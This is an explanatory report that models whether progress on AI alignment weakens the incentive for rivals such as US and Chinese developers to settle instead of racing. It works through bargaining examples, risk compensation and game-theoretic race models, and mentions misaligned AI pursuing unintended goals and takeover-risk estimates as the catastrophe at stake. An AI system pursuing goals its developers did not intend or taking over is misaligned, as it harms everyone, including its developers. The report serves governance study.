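# Whether progress on alignment weakens the incentive for a cooperative settlement

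## The argument and a simple model of it

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build transformative AI, meaning systems that would change economies and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several of the companies' leaders accept that such a system could cause a catastrophe for everyone, including its developers, if it pursued goals nobody intended. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Careful alignment work takes time, and developers who fear that a rival will overtake them have little. A race therefore makes the catastrophe more likely, which gives the competitors a shared reason to make a deal.

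Two rivals, either companies or states, must decide whether to race or to settle. A settlement is an agreement to limit the race, to share its proceeds, or both. Each rival compares the terms on offer with its disagreement point, which is what it expects to get without a settlement (here, the value of racing). If settling is worth more to the two together than racing, the difference is the surplus, and some division of the proceeds will leave both better off than a race would. If alignment research goes well, the race becomes less likely to end in ruin, so the disagreement points rise, and they rise most for whichever rival expects to win. The surplus may shrink until a deal is no longer worth the trouble.

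The premise predates the current AI industry. In an outline of a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that an accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to one party. They thought states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from nuclear arms control, because merely developing AI puts everyone at risk. They also thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. This implies, though they did not say so, that whatever lowers the risk also lowers the chance of a ban.

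*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) includes the same motive among five factors that help competing companies cooperate on safety. It calls this factor "Shared Downside", meaning a large loss for everybody if nobody cooperates. The other four are trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, little exposure if the other side cheats, and little to gain from cheating. Progress on alignment directly reduces the shared downside and may leave the other four unchanged.

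In 2026 a contributor to an online forum on AI safety argued that solving alignment without cooperation is destabilising, because it removes the shared danger that had been the main restraint on racing. People who want to win the race have made a similar point. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) argues that America cannot truly win until its AI loyally pursues American goals. On this view, a breakthrough in alignment would make victory worth having. Better control would also weaken an objection to racing from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute argues that a race makes sense only if somebody can win it, and that the winner may be unable to control what it has built.

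### Two worked cases

This model is an original illustration, and none of the works cited uses it in this form. Let a good outcome be worth 1 in total. The leader, the party more likely to win the race, wins with probability p, and the laggard wins with probability 1 − p. The race risk, r, is the parties' estimate of the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both. The settlement risk, k, is the probability of the same catastrophe if they settle and proceed under the agreement. A party gets nothing if it loses the race or if there is a catastrophe.

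Racing is then worth (1 − r)p to the leader and (1 − r)(1 − p) to the laggard, for a total of 1 − r. A settlement is worth 1 − k to the two together, so the surplus from settling is r − k. This assumes that value is linear in share, so that half of the proceeds is worth half as much as the whole.

If p is 0.7, r is 0.4 and k is 0.1, the leader expects 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 from racing and the laggard expects 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Settling is worth 0.90 in total, so the surplus is 0.30. The leader will refuse anything less than 0.42, which is 47% of the proceeds. If the two split the surplus equally, a common convention in bargaining theory, the leader gets 0.57, or 63% of the proceeds. It accepts a share smaller than its 70% chance of winning the race because settling raises the chance that there is a prize at all from 60% to 90%.

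In the second case alignment research has brought r down to 0.1 and k down to 0.05.

| | Dangerous race | Safer race |
|---|---|---|
| Race risk, r | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Settlement risk, k | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Racing, to the leader | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Racing, to the laggard | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Settling, to both together | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Surplus | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Leader's minimum share | 47% | 66% |
| Leader's share if they split the surplus equally | 63% | 69% |
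| Surplus after a cost of 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

The last row allows for the burden of making and policing a deal. If that burden is 0.08, the first deal is worth making and the second is not. The figure is arbitrary, but there are reasons to think the real burden is high. Shulman and Armstrong noted that AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so checking compliance would require very intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers across each country. A party that cheated successfully in secret might also become too strong to punish.

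The range of settlements that benefit both sides also narrows. In the dangerous race, both gain if the leader's share is between 47% and 80%, but in the safer race it must be between 66% and about 72%. A fairly small misjudgement about what the other side will accept is then enough to make the talks fail.

### The gap between the two risks

It would be easy to read the two cases as saying that danger produces deals and safety prevents them. The surplus depends on r − k, though, and a high r does little for a settlement if k is nearly as high. With r at 0.40 and k at 0.35 the surplus is 0.05, the same as in the safer race, although the parties are in far more danger. Rivals who think that the technology will probably kill them however slowly they build it have little reason to agree to build it slowly. (They have an excellent reason to agree never to build it, but that is a settlement with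 a k near zero, and it gives up the prize.)

Most people who have written about this believe that the gap is currently wide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued in *Against racing to AGI* that racing would substantially raise catastrophic risk and make technical safety research less likely to work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover under several levels of political will. His estimate was 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Using those figures as k and r gives a surplus of 0.68. This is best taken as an upper limit, since developers in a real race would probably make some effort, as the intermediate plans assume. The figures are also one person's judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its 2026 proposal on the same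 gap. As Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier development so that both have enough time to become confident in their systems.

Whether progress on alignment closes the gap depends on whether people in a hurry can use it. The extra cost or delay of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one is called the safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and gives it a precise form. In the paper's model, each developer divides its computing power between safety and performance, and one parameter sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When that parameter is large, so is the tax. The tax can also be near zero or negative. The paper's example is the self-driving car,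 which few people will buy unless it is both capable and safe. When there is little or no trade-off between safety and performance, developers in the model keep safety high even if they are closely matched, which is when they would normally be expected to cut corners. Closely matched developers who do not cut corners have an r not much above k.

In the dangerous race, where r is 0.40 and k is 0.10, a discovery could either lower the surplus or raise it. A new training technique that takes almost no time or money might halve both risks, to 0.20 and 0.05. Everyone would be safer, but the surplus would also halve, from 0.30 to 0.15. A testing programme that works very well but takes two years would have the opposite effect on the surplus. No racer would wait for it, so r would stay at 0.40, while parties to a settlement could use it to bring k down to 0.02. The surplus would rise to 0.38. Alignment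 research that produces slow methods like this one strengthens the case for a deal, because a deal gives the parties time to use them.

The surplus, however, can never exceed r, because k cannot fall below zero. Once methods that demand little of developers have brought the race risk below 0.08, no slow method, however good, can make a deal whose downsides amount to 0.08 worth signing. Alignment researchers have good reason to prefer the less demanding methods, because developers will adopt them without a treaty.

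### How bad the catastrophe is

The model so far treats defeat as being as bad as the catastrophe, but most people would rather live under a rival than die. Suppose each rival regards the catastrophe as worse than defeat by an amount C, measured against a prize of 1. The surplus then becomes (r − k)(1 + 2C), because a settlement spares both parties some chance of that extra loss. In the safer race, with its gap of 0.05, the surplus reaches 0.08 when C is 0.3. Above that the deal is worth making again, so a rival who thinks extinction is several times worse than losing will still want it.

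That is a serious weakness in the argument as people usually put it. Progress on alignment still reduces the incentive to settle, since halving the gap halves the surplus, but a deal could remain worthwhile until the risk is very low.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose to race or to pause, and calculated how bad a loss of control must be for pausing to be the better choice. They assumed that a racing state accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. By their formula, if two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, a state will join its rival's pause when the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. With a 5% risk, that threshold rises to about 2.9. Safer racing therefore makes states less willing to pause in their model too, but a government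 that took extinction at all seriously would consider it bad enough to meet either threshold.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, gives a simpler threshold. If both sides have paused, neither gains by breaking the pause as long as the probability of doom is above 1/(1 + D), where D is how many times worse doom is than winning is good. The threshold is 10% if D is 9 and 1% if D is 99. Progress that lowers the risk from 15% to 5% therefore gives a side a reason to break the pause if its D is 9, but not if its D is 99. The essay also notes that a side with a head start may prefer an open race to a mutual pause if the risk is low enough.

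It is hard to say where actual leaders stand on this scale. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials have a low C, or behave as if they did, and the simple model is about right for them.

### Rivals who see different risks

Nobody can measure r or k, so each side relies on its own beliefs about them, and these may differ. Suppose the leader believes the figures of the safer race and the laggard believes those of the dangerous one. The leader insists on at least 66% of the proceeds, while the laggard would settle for 20%, so there is still plenty of room for a deal. That deal would favor the more optimistic side, which gives each side a motive to sound less worried than it is. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with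 the most optimistic estimates of the risk to take the lead anyway, which suggests that the optimist and the leader will often be the same party.

Disagreement about who is ahead does more damage, and how much depends on the race risk. Rivals can strike a deal only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than (1 − k)/(1 − r). If the leader is 80% sure of winning and the laggard thinks the race is even, their estimates add up to 130%. They can still agree in the dangerous race, where the limit is 150%, but not in the safer race, where it is about 106%. Progress on alignment therefore leaves rivals much less room to overestimate their own chances and still reach a deal.

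Beliefs can also change when the facts have not. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, an essay in favour of such plans, concedes that good plans might give people an excuse to call for full speed ahead, which would be disastrous if the plans did not work well enough. In the model, the parties would believe that r is 0.1 when it is really 0.4. The settlement would be as valuable as ever, but neither party would see a reason to sign it. Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions have lately been moving the other way, and cite the open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023. These show rising concern, but they are weaker evidence of what a government would give up because of it.

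### Reasons to compromise that have nothing to do with catastrophe

A fall in r − k removes the whole surplus only if all of it came from avoiding the catastrophe. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives a reason to settle that doesn't depend on a catastrophe. In its example, two movements are racing to control the first general AI. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wild habitat. Each has a 50% chance of winning and values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race. But the ecologists care most about diversity of species and about large, majestic animals, and much less about vast numbers of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove much of the suffering while leaving what the ecologists value most. Tomasik supposes that this compromise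 would give each side a guaranteed value of 60.

The gain arises because the two sides want somewhat different things, so each can give up what it values least. In the model, this would raise the value of the settled outcome from 1 to 1.2. With the risks of the safer race, settling is then worth 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 and racing 0.90, so the surplus is 0.24, well above a cost of 0.08. Even if alignment were perfect and both risks were zero, a surplus of 0.20 would remain. It is doubtful how much of this carries over to two AI companies, or to Washington and Beijing, because rivals who both want the same market or the same military supremacy have less to trade than ecologists and welfarists do.

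Tomasik proposes dividing the proceeds according to each side's odds of winning, and he cites the political scientist James Fearon for the view that two fully informed states should always prefer such a bargain to a war. The simple model is consistent with this in the limiting case where r equals k, because the leader's minimum share is then exactly p. Tomasik grants that "might makes right" in such bargains and sees no way around it.

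He also describes agents who would rather gamble, though he thinks they are rare. If an agent values a resource by the square of its amount, half of it for certain is worth a quarter as much as the whole, while an even chance at all of it is worth half as much. Risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average, instead adds to the surplus, as does anything else the parties fear from a race. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* lists misuse, social instability and conflict between states as dangers that a moratorium would reduce even if alignment is easy.

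### What happens to the risk itself

A weaker incentive to settle does not by itself make the world more dangerous, as a rough comparison of the two cases shows. With the cost of 0.08 included, the rivals settle in the dangerous case and race in the safer one, but the probability of catastrophe is 10% in both, because k in the first case happens to equal r in the second. Alignment research has cut the risk of racing by three quarters, yet the world is no safer than it would have been under the earlier deal. The leader has gained, from 0.53 after its half of the costs to 0.63, and the laggard has lost a little, from 0.29 to 0.27. If the research had cut r only to 12%, with k again at 5%, the surplus of 0.07 would still have been too small to cover the cost of a deal, and catastrophe would have been more likely than before the progress.

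This all assumes that the rivals would have made the first deal. Otherwise, they would have raced at a risk of 40%. Progress that lowers the race risk to 12% but prevents the settlement still reduces the overall risk, unless the settlement had a better than 93% chance of happening and holding.

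## When safer technology leads to more risk-taking

The risk from racing also depends on how developers respond to safer technology, which this report has so far left out. Progress on alignment may lead them to go further or faster than they would otherwise have dared, which economists call risk compensation. If developers compensate a little, racing still becomes safer as alignment improves, but by less than the technical progress suggests. If they compensate fully, the race stays as dangerous as it was, so the first step in the argument that progress removes the reason for a deal is false.

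### One developer with no rivals

The economist Philip Trammell sets out the simplest case in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). A single AI lab deploys a system that either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. Let x be the system's capability, counting both how powerful it is and how widely the lab deploys it, and let s be the amount of safety work. People outside the lab do the safety work first, and then the lab chooses x. The probability of survival is exp(−x/s), which is 100% when x is zero and falls as x rises, but more slowly when s is larger. The lab values catastrophe at 0 and survival at x + v, where v is the value of life without the system.

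The lab chooses its capability, x, to maximize exp(−x/s) × (x + v). A small increase in x raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(x + v) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/s. The lab stops where these rates are equal, at x = s − v. If s is smaller than v, it deploys nothing dangerous. Once s exceeds v, each extra unit of safety work leads the lab to add one unit of capability.

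Whether safety work makes anyone safer depends on v. If v is zero, the lab finds life without AI no better than the catastrophe. It then always sets x equal to s, and the probability of survival stays at 37% however much safety work people do. If v is positive, which Trammell considers more likely, x rises proportionally faster than s, so safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Safety work helps only if v is negative, meaning that the lab prefers the catastrophe to going without AI.

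Trammell compares capability to carrots and survival to potatoes. If a government pays for a better way of growing carrots, carrots become cheaper and people eat more of them, but they won't necessarily spend the savings on potatoes. Similarly, safety work lets a lab gain more capability for the same reduction in the chance of survival, and the lab mostly uses this to increase capability.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the lab can always get more by raising x. Trammell considers this unrealistic and also examines a version in which x has a ceiling. In that version, the lab offsets safety improvements by raising x until it reaches the ceiling, after which the full benefit of further safety work is a higher chance of survival. The table shows this with v at 1 and the ceiling at 3.

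| Safety work, s | Capability the lab chooses, x | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3 | 26% | 2.96 |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 3.62 |

Aviation has followed roughly this path. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements led people to start flying, and later ones made each flight much safer.

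The last column shows that the lab considers itself better off at every step, including those where the risk goes up. So progress on safety can make going ahead more attractive without making it less dangerous. As safety improves, a lab in the upper half of the table would become less interested in an agreement to hold back, while everyone else would have more reason to want one.

### When people compensate

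The classic evidence is a 1975 study, cited by Trammell, in which the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell also cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where the evidence for a large effect seems to be especially strong. But many studies in other fields, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, have found that people offset little or none of the added safety. Trammell still thinks there must be some effect, because drivers would obviously take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. He adds that the effect may take years to appear, because people have to notice that their cars have become safer before they change how they drive.

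The ceiling could explain why racing drivers differ from everyone else. An airline would gain little from flying recklessly, even if it could do so safely, because its passengers would save a few minutes at most. It already flies at close to the speed it would choose if crashes were impossible. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, so fear of a crash holds the driver back from something valuable. The more a danger keeps people from doing what they would like to do, the larger the compensation should be.

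Trammell says he doesn't know which of these better describes AI. He suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. A commenter on the essay objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and that AI developers were showing very little. If the world develops AI at full speed whatever the danger, safety work has no restraint to weaken and is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the systems of 2024, but he expected restraint to matter more once developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits at a large risk.

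Even if developers do not respond to safer technology by taking more risks, safety work may not be a substitute for an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the main scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, lowers this to 54%. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes into capability research lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4%. With the extra safety effort, each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up, and a deal on speed would still remove about 50 percentage points of risk. The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison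 between policies is more informative than the levels.

The same commenter distinguished safety work that removes danger from safety work that reveals it. Evaluations of what a model can do, for example, don't make the model safer, but they help developers and governments judge how much to worry. The commenter thought much technical safety work was valuable mainly for revealing danger. When most developers are holding back, the one to fear is the outlier who sees no danger and presses ahead, and shared evidence about the risk makes such outliers less likely. Trammell had recommended evaluations, along with legal caps on capability, as work less likely to be offset by greater risk-taking. Both kinds of safety work are called alignment research, but work that reveals danger rivals had underestimated gives them more reason to make a deal.

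Overestimating how much safety work has achieved can lower the chance of survival. If the lab in Trammell's model always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it sets x at 2s − v. With v at zero and no ceiling, the probability of survival drops from 37% to 14%. Another commenter concluded that when people overestimate what a safety measure has accomplished, it is worth publicising how little it has done.

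### Two states in a race

The lab in Trammell's model has no competitors, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds a rival. The paper is a draft that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe as preliminary, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the research organisation that issued it, lists no journal version on the paper's web page, and researchers were still citing the 2022 draft in 2026.

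In the model, two states compete for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate its rivals. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, both states see their levels and then simultaneously choose whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can use either the most powerful version its knowledge allows, called full implementation, or a weaker version that it understands better. At the end of the period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

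An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. A more powerful version is more likely to succeed but also more dangerous, because the risk of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys. Full deployment is riskier than partial deployment, which is one level below the state's knowledge. If the two states deploy versions of different power, the state with the stronger version gets the first chance to end the race. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk, so it benefits a state to be patient, provided the other state does not reach that level first or gamble in the meantime.

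A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is for a state, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as the disaster). It is assumed to be below 1, so each state would rather lose than have a disaster. (If the race never ended, each would suffer a loss smaller than e.) States care only about these outcomes, and each does the best it can given what it expects from the other.

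Stafford and colleagues then ask how the total risk of disaster over the whole race changes as full deployment becomes safer. Their first example sets enmity at 0.3, so a disaster is more than three times as bad as losing. Partial deployment has a 5% risk of disaster, and each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level each period. The leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. When there is more than one equilibrium, they use the one with the lowest total risk, so their results are best cases.

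If full deployment carries a risk of more than about 20%, both states wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. The leader waits partly because it expects this caution, which makes the laggard catching up less of a threat. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys its weaker version immediately, and both deploy fully if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

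Solving the model for particular values gives the total risks in the next table, with a second column for an enmity of 0.6.

| Risk of disaster from each full deployment | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

Suppose researchers cut the risk of full deployment from 25% to 15%. This could do no harm if the states behaved as before. But when enmity is 0.3, both states respond by no longer waiting, and the total risk rises from 4% to 16%. Further progress then reduces the total risk, because the states are already deploying fully and can't respond by deploying more, like Trammell's lab in the lower rows of its table. The total falls below 4% again only when full deployment has a risk of about 3.5%, which is less than the risk that the weaker version had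 at the beginning.

With an enmity of 0.6, the same discovery lowers the total risk from 27% to 16%, because these states were going to gamble anyway. They start to hold back only when the risk from full deployment is above about 31%, and even at the highest risks the leader keeps using its weaker version. Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model and often makes it much more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more reliably useful. Modest progress is most likely to raise the total risk when rivals dislike losing but are still careful.

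Proposition 1 is a proven, general version of this result for states that are tied at level 2. It applies if partial deployment is safe enough and the level-1 technology has an intermediate chance of working. Total risk then rises steadily with the risk of full deployment until that risk reaches a threshold. At the threshold, total risk drops because the states switch to the weaker version, and above it total risk stays constant at the lower level. In the example with low enmity, it drops from about 22% to 9%. There is no proof for a race with a leader and a laggard, but numerical calculations over a wide range of parameters gave the same result.

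The proposition also holds if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, or if there are more than two racers. If level 3 is no safer than the others, total risk still rises and then falls as full deployment becomes more dangerous. The model leaves out negotiation and any way for a state to speed up its research by spending more on it.

Military powers have so far refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly for fear of horrific mistakes, and a partial improvement in reliability might change their minds. The paper therefore suggests that it could be better to hold back the results of safety research until they would greatly reduce risk, or to work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Trammell makes a similar suggestion about medium-capability systems. Either approach is hard to follow because a researcher would have to know how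 cautious the competitors are and how close they are to giving up their caution. Wrongly withholding results would do the most harm between bitter rivals, who are the most likely to be deploying already.

A competitor's position in the race also affects how much risk it takes. A laggard facing a hated rival may gamble on a technology it barely understands because it has little other hope of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may become more careful. A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working. If either is low, the laggard doesn't bother to gamble, and the unequal race is safer.

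### An experiment with real people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Each participant played a company developing a technology and in every round chose between Safe and Unsafe development, after seeing what the other had done so far. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

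Unsafe also paid better in each round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. However, a setback could wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers and players who always chose Safe faced no such risk.

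The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and expected the 90% group to be more cautious. But participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and the groups differed by about 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference.) This looks like mild risk compensation, but the researchers added the 10% group later, and about 69% of its participants were South African, against 23% in the 60% group. The effect of the risk level was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics and looked only at decisions after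 the first round.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In a regression that included both players' previous choices and their positions, players whose rival had just played Unsafe had 2.4 times the odds of playing Unsafe next. The preregistered analysis, which allowed each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe, found an odds ratio of only about 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

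The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of switching to Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and only when the regression controlled for each player's first move. Among people who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play it again. Overall, choices were more closely related to the opponent's behaviour than to the level of risk or the player's position. The researchers chose the analyses behind all the findings about opponents and positions after their planned comparisons had failed, and they acknowledge that these analyses do not establish cause.

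The game grew out of an evolutionary model, one in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move. In the version by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, each player is either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe player develops faster by a factor S but loses everything with some probability. When the race is short and the prize is large, there are three regions:

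- If the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3S), safe play is better for everyone and spreads.
- If it is between 1 − 1/S and 1 − 1/(3S), safe play would be better for everyone but unsafe play spreads.
- If it is below 1 − 1/S, unsafe play is better for everyone and spreads.

With the experiment's speed advantage of 1.5, the two boundaries are at about 33% and 78%, so each of the three risk levels tested falls in a different region. Lowering the risk from 90% to 60% should make a population of careful developers reckless and leave them all worse off, an extreme form of risk compensation. But the participants were about equally reckless at both levels.

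Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that the problem is sometimes reversed in long races, where the income from each round matters more than the final prize. Developers then stay safe even though the risk is low enough for everyone to gain from going faster. They also found less unsafe behaviour when a few developers had many more connections than the rest.

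To explain what their participants did, Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The new model reproduces the broad pattern, but it fits best when success has little influence on whom players copy and they often switch strategy at random. At a 90% maximum risk, the model favours players who start safely and then copy. Against an Unsafe opponent, these players always stay half a step behind and so never face the setback. This advantage is peculiar to the game, because losing on purpose would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that hits everyone.

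### What an agreement would be worth

The payoffs in these three studies show how much the players would gain from a treaty, although none of the studies includes an offer, a negotiation or a treaty.

Suppose the two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* could agree that neither would deploy anything until one of them had mastered the technology. There would be no disaster, and their combined loss would be e, the enmity, which falls on whichever state lost. In a race with a total disaster risk of R, their combined loss is 2R + (1 − R)e. The surplus from settling is the difference, R(2 − e). With an enmity of 0.3, the surplus is 0.06 when full deployment carries a 25% risk of disaster. When safety research lowers that risk to 15%, the surplus rises to 0.27.

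So over this range, contrary to the original argument, progress makes a settlement more valuable, because both states are worse off in the new race. The leader's expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.17 and the laggard's from 0.27 to 0.41, while under the agreement they would expect to lose about 0.06 and 0.24. Trammell's lab, by contrast, always gains from safety work because it has no rival who will use the same advance to take more risks. For the states, only much larger progress would bring the surplus back down to its earlier level. With an enmity of 0.6, however, the improvement from 25% to 15% shrinks the surplus from 0.37 to 0.22, as the simple model predicts.

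The agreement would need enforcement. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and both states are at level 2. Each expects to lose 0.15 if both keep waiting, but only 0.125 if it breaks the agreement once with a partial deployment and goes unpunished. Joint rules can serve as a commitment in such cases. In the model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak rules that bind only the companies adapting a general-purpose system for particular uses can reduce safety, while suitable standards that also bind the system's creator improve both safety and performance.

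A party's willingness to race is poor evidence about whether it would sign a deal. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. Each firm would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway, so it may as well try to win. Yet the same firms can gain by credibly committing to go slower, because competitors respond by slowing down too.

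The payoffs in the experiment fit the original argument better. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each when the maximum risk was 90%, 27 when it was 60% and 61 when it was 10%. Compared with always choosing Unsafe, a binding agreement to play Safe would have gained each player about 52 units at the highest risk and 32 at the middle one, but lost them about 2 at the lowest. Participants could not make such an agreement, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who share a danger would agree to avoid it, or whether they would lose interest as the danger fell.

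## How knowing a rival's position changes the race

The players in that experiment could always see who was ahead, and so could the two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. AI developers can see much less of their rivals' progress. They publish some results and release some systems, but a company may use its strongest model internally for months before outsiders hear of it, and governments hide more than companies do. What rivals know about each other affects how much safety they give up to win, and therefore what they would gain from agreeing not to give up any.

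Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave the first formal treatment of this question in *Racing to the Precipice*. They compared races in which competitors know no one's abilities, not even their own, with races in which they know only their own or everyone's. They were surprised to find that competitors took the fewest risks when they knew no one's abilities.

### How safe the winner will be

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster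 is worth 0 to everyone.

Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so m measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If m is 10, a team will seldom change the result by dropping all its precautions. If m is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any. A lower safety tax has the same effect as a larger m. If alignment research halved the points a team loses by being completely safe, the race would be equivalent to one with m twice as large.

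Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/m. Winning is worth s to it and another team's winning is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/m. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

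s = m/(en).

If m is at least en, they choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − m/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers at the time were close to the situation of a team that does not know its own capability. The researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. This is probably less true of today's leading developers, who have a better idea of what they will gain from additional computing power.

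If each of two teams knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, each chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Weak teams take the most risks because extra danger only matters to a team if it wins, and a weak team probably won't. The more capable team still wins every time, since both follow the same rule. Disasters therefore come mainly from races in which both teams are weak.

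If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the two best teams, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard must set its own safety below s − Δ to overtake, so winning gets it just under that amount. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, where the two outcomes are equal. The leader would like to be safer than that, but the laggard would then lower its own safety and win. The leader can be completely safe without being overtaken only if its known lead is at least e.

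The next table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with m at 1.5, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

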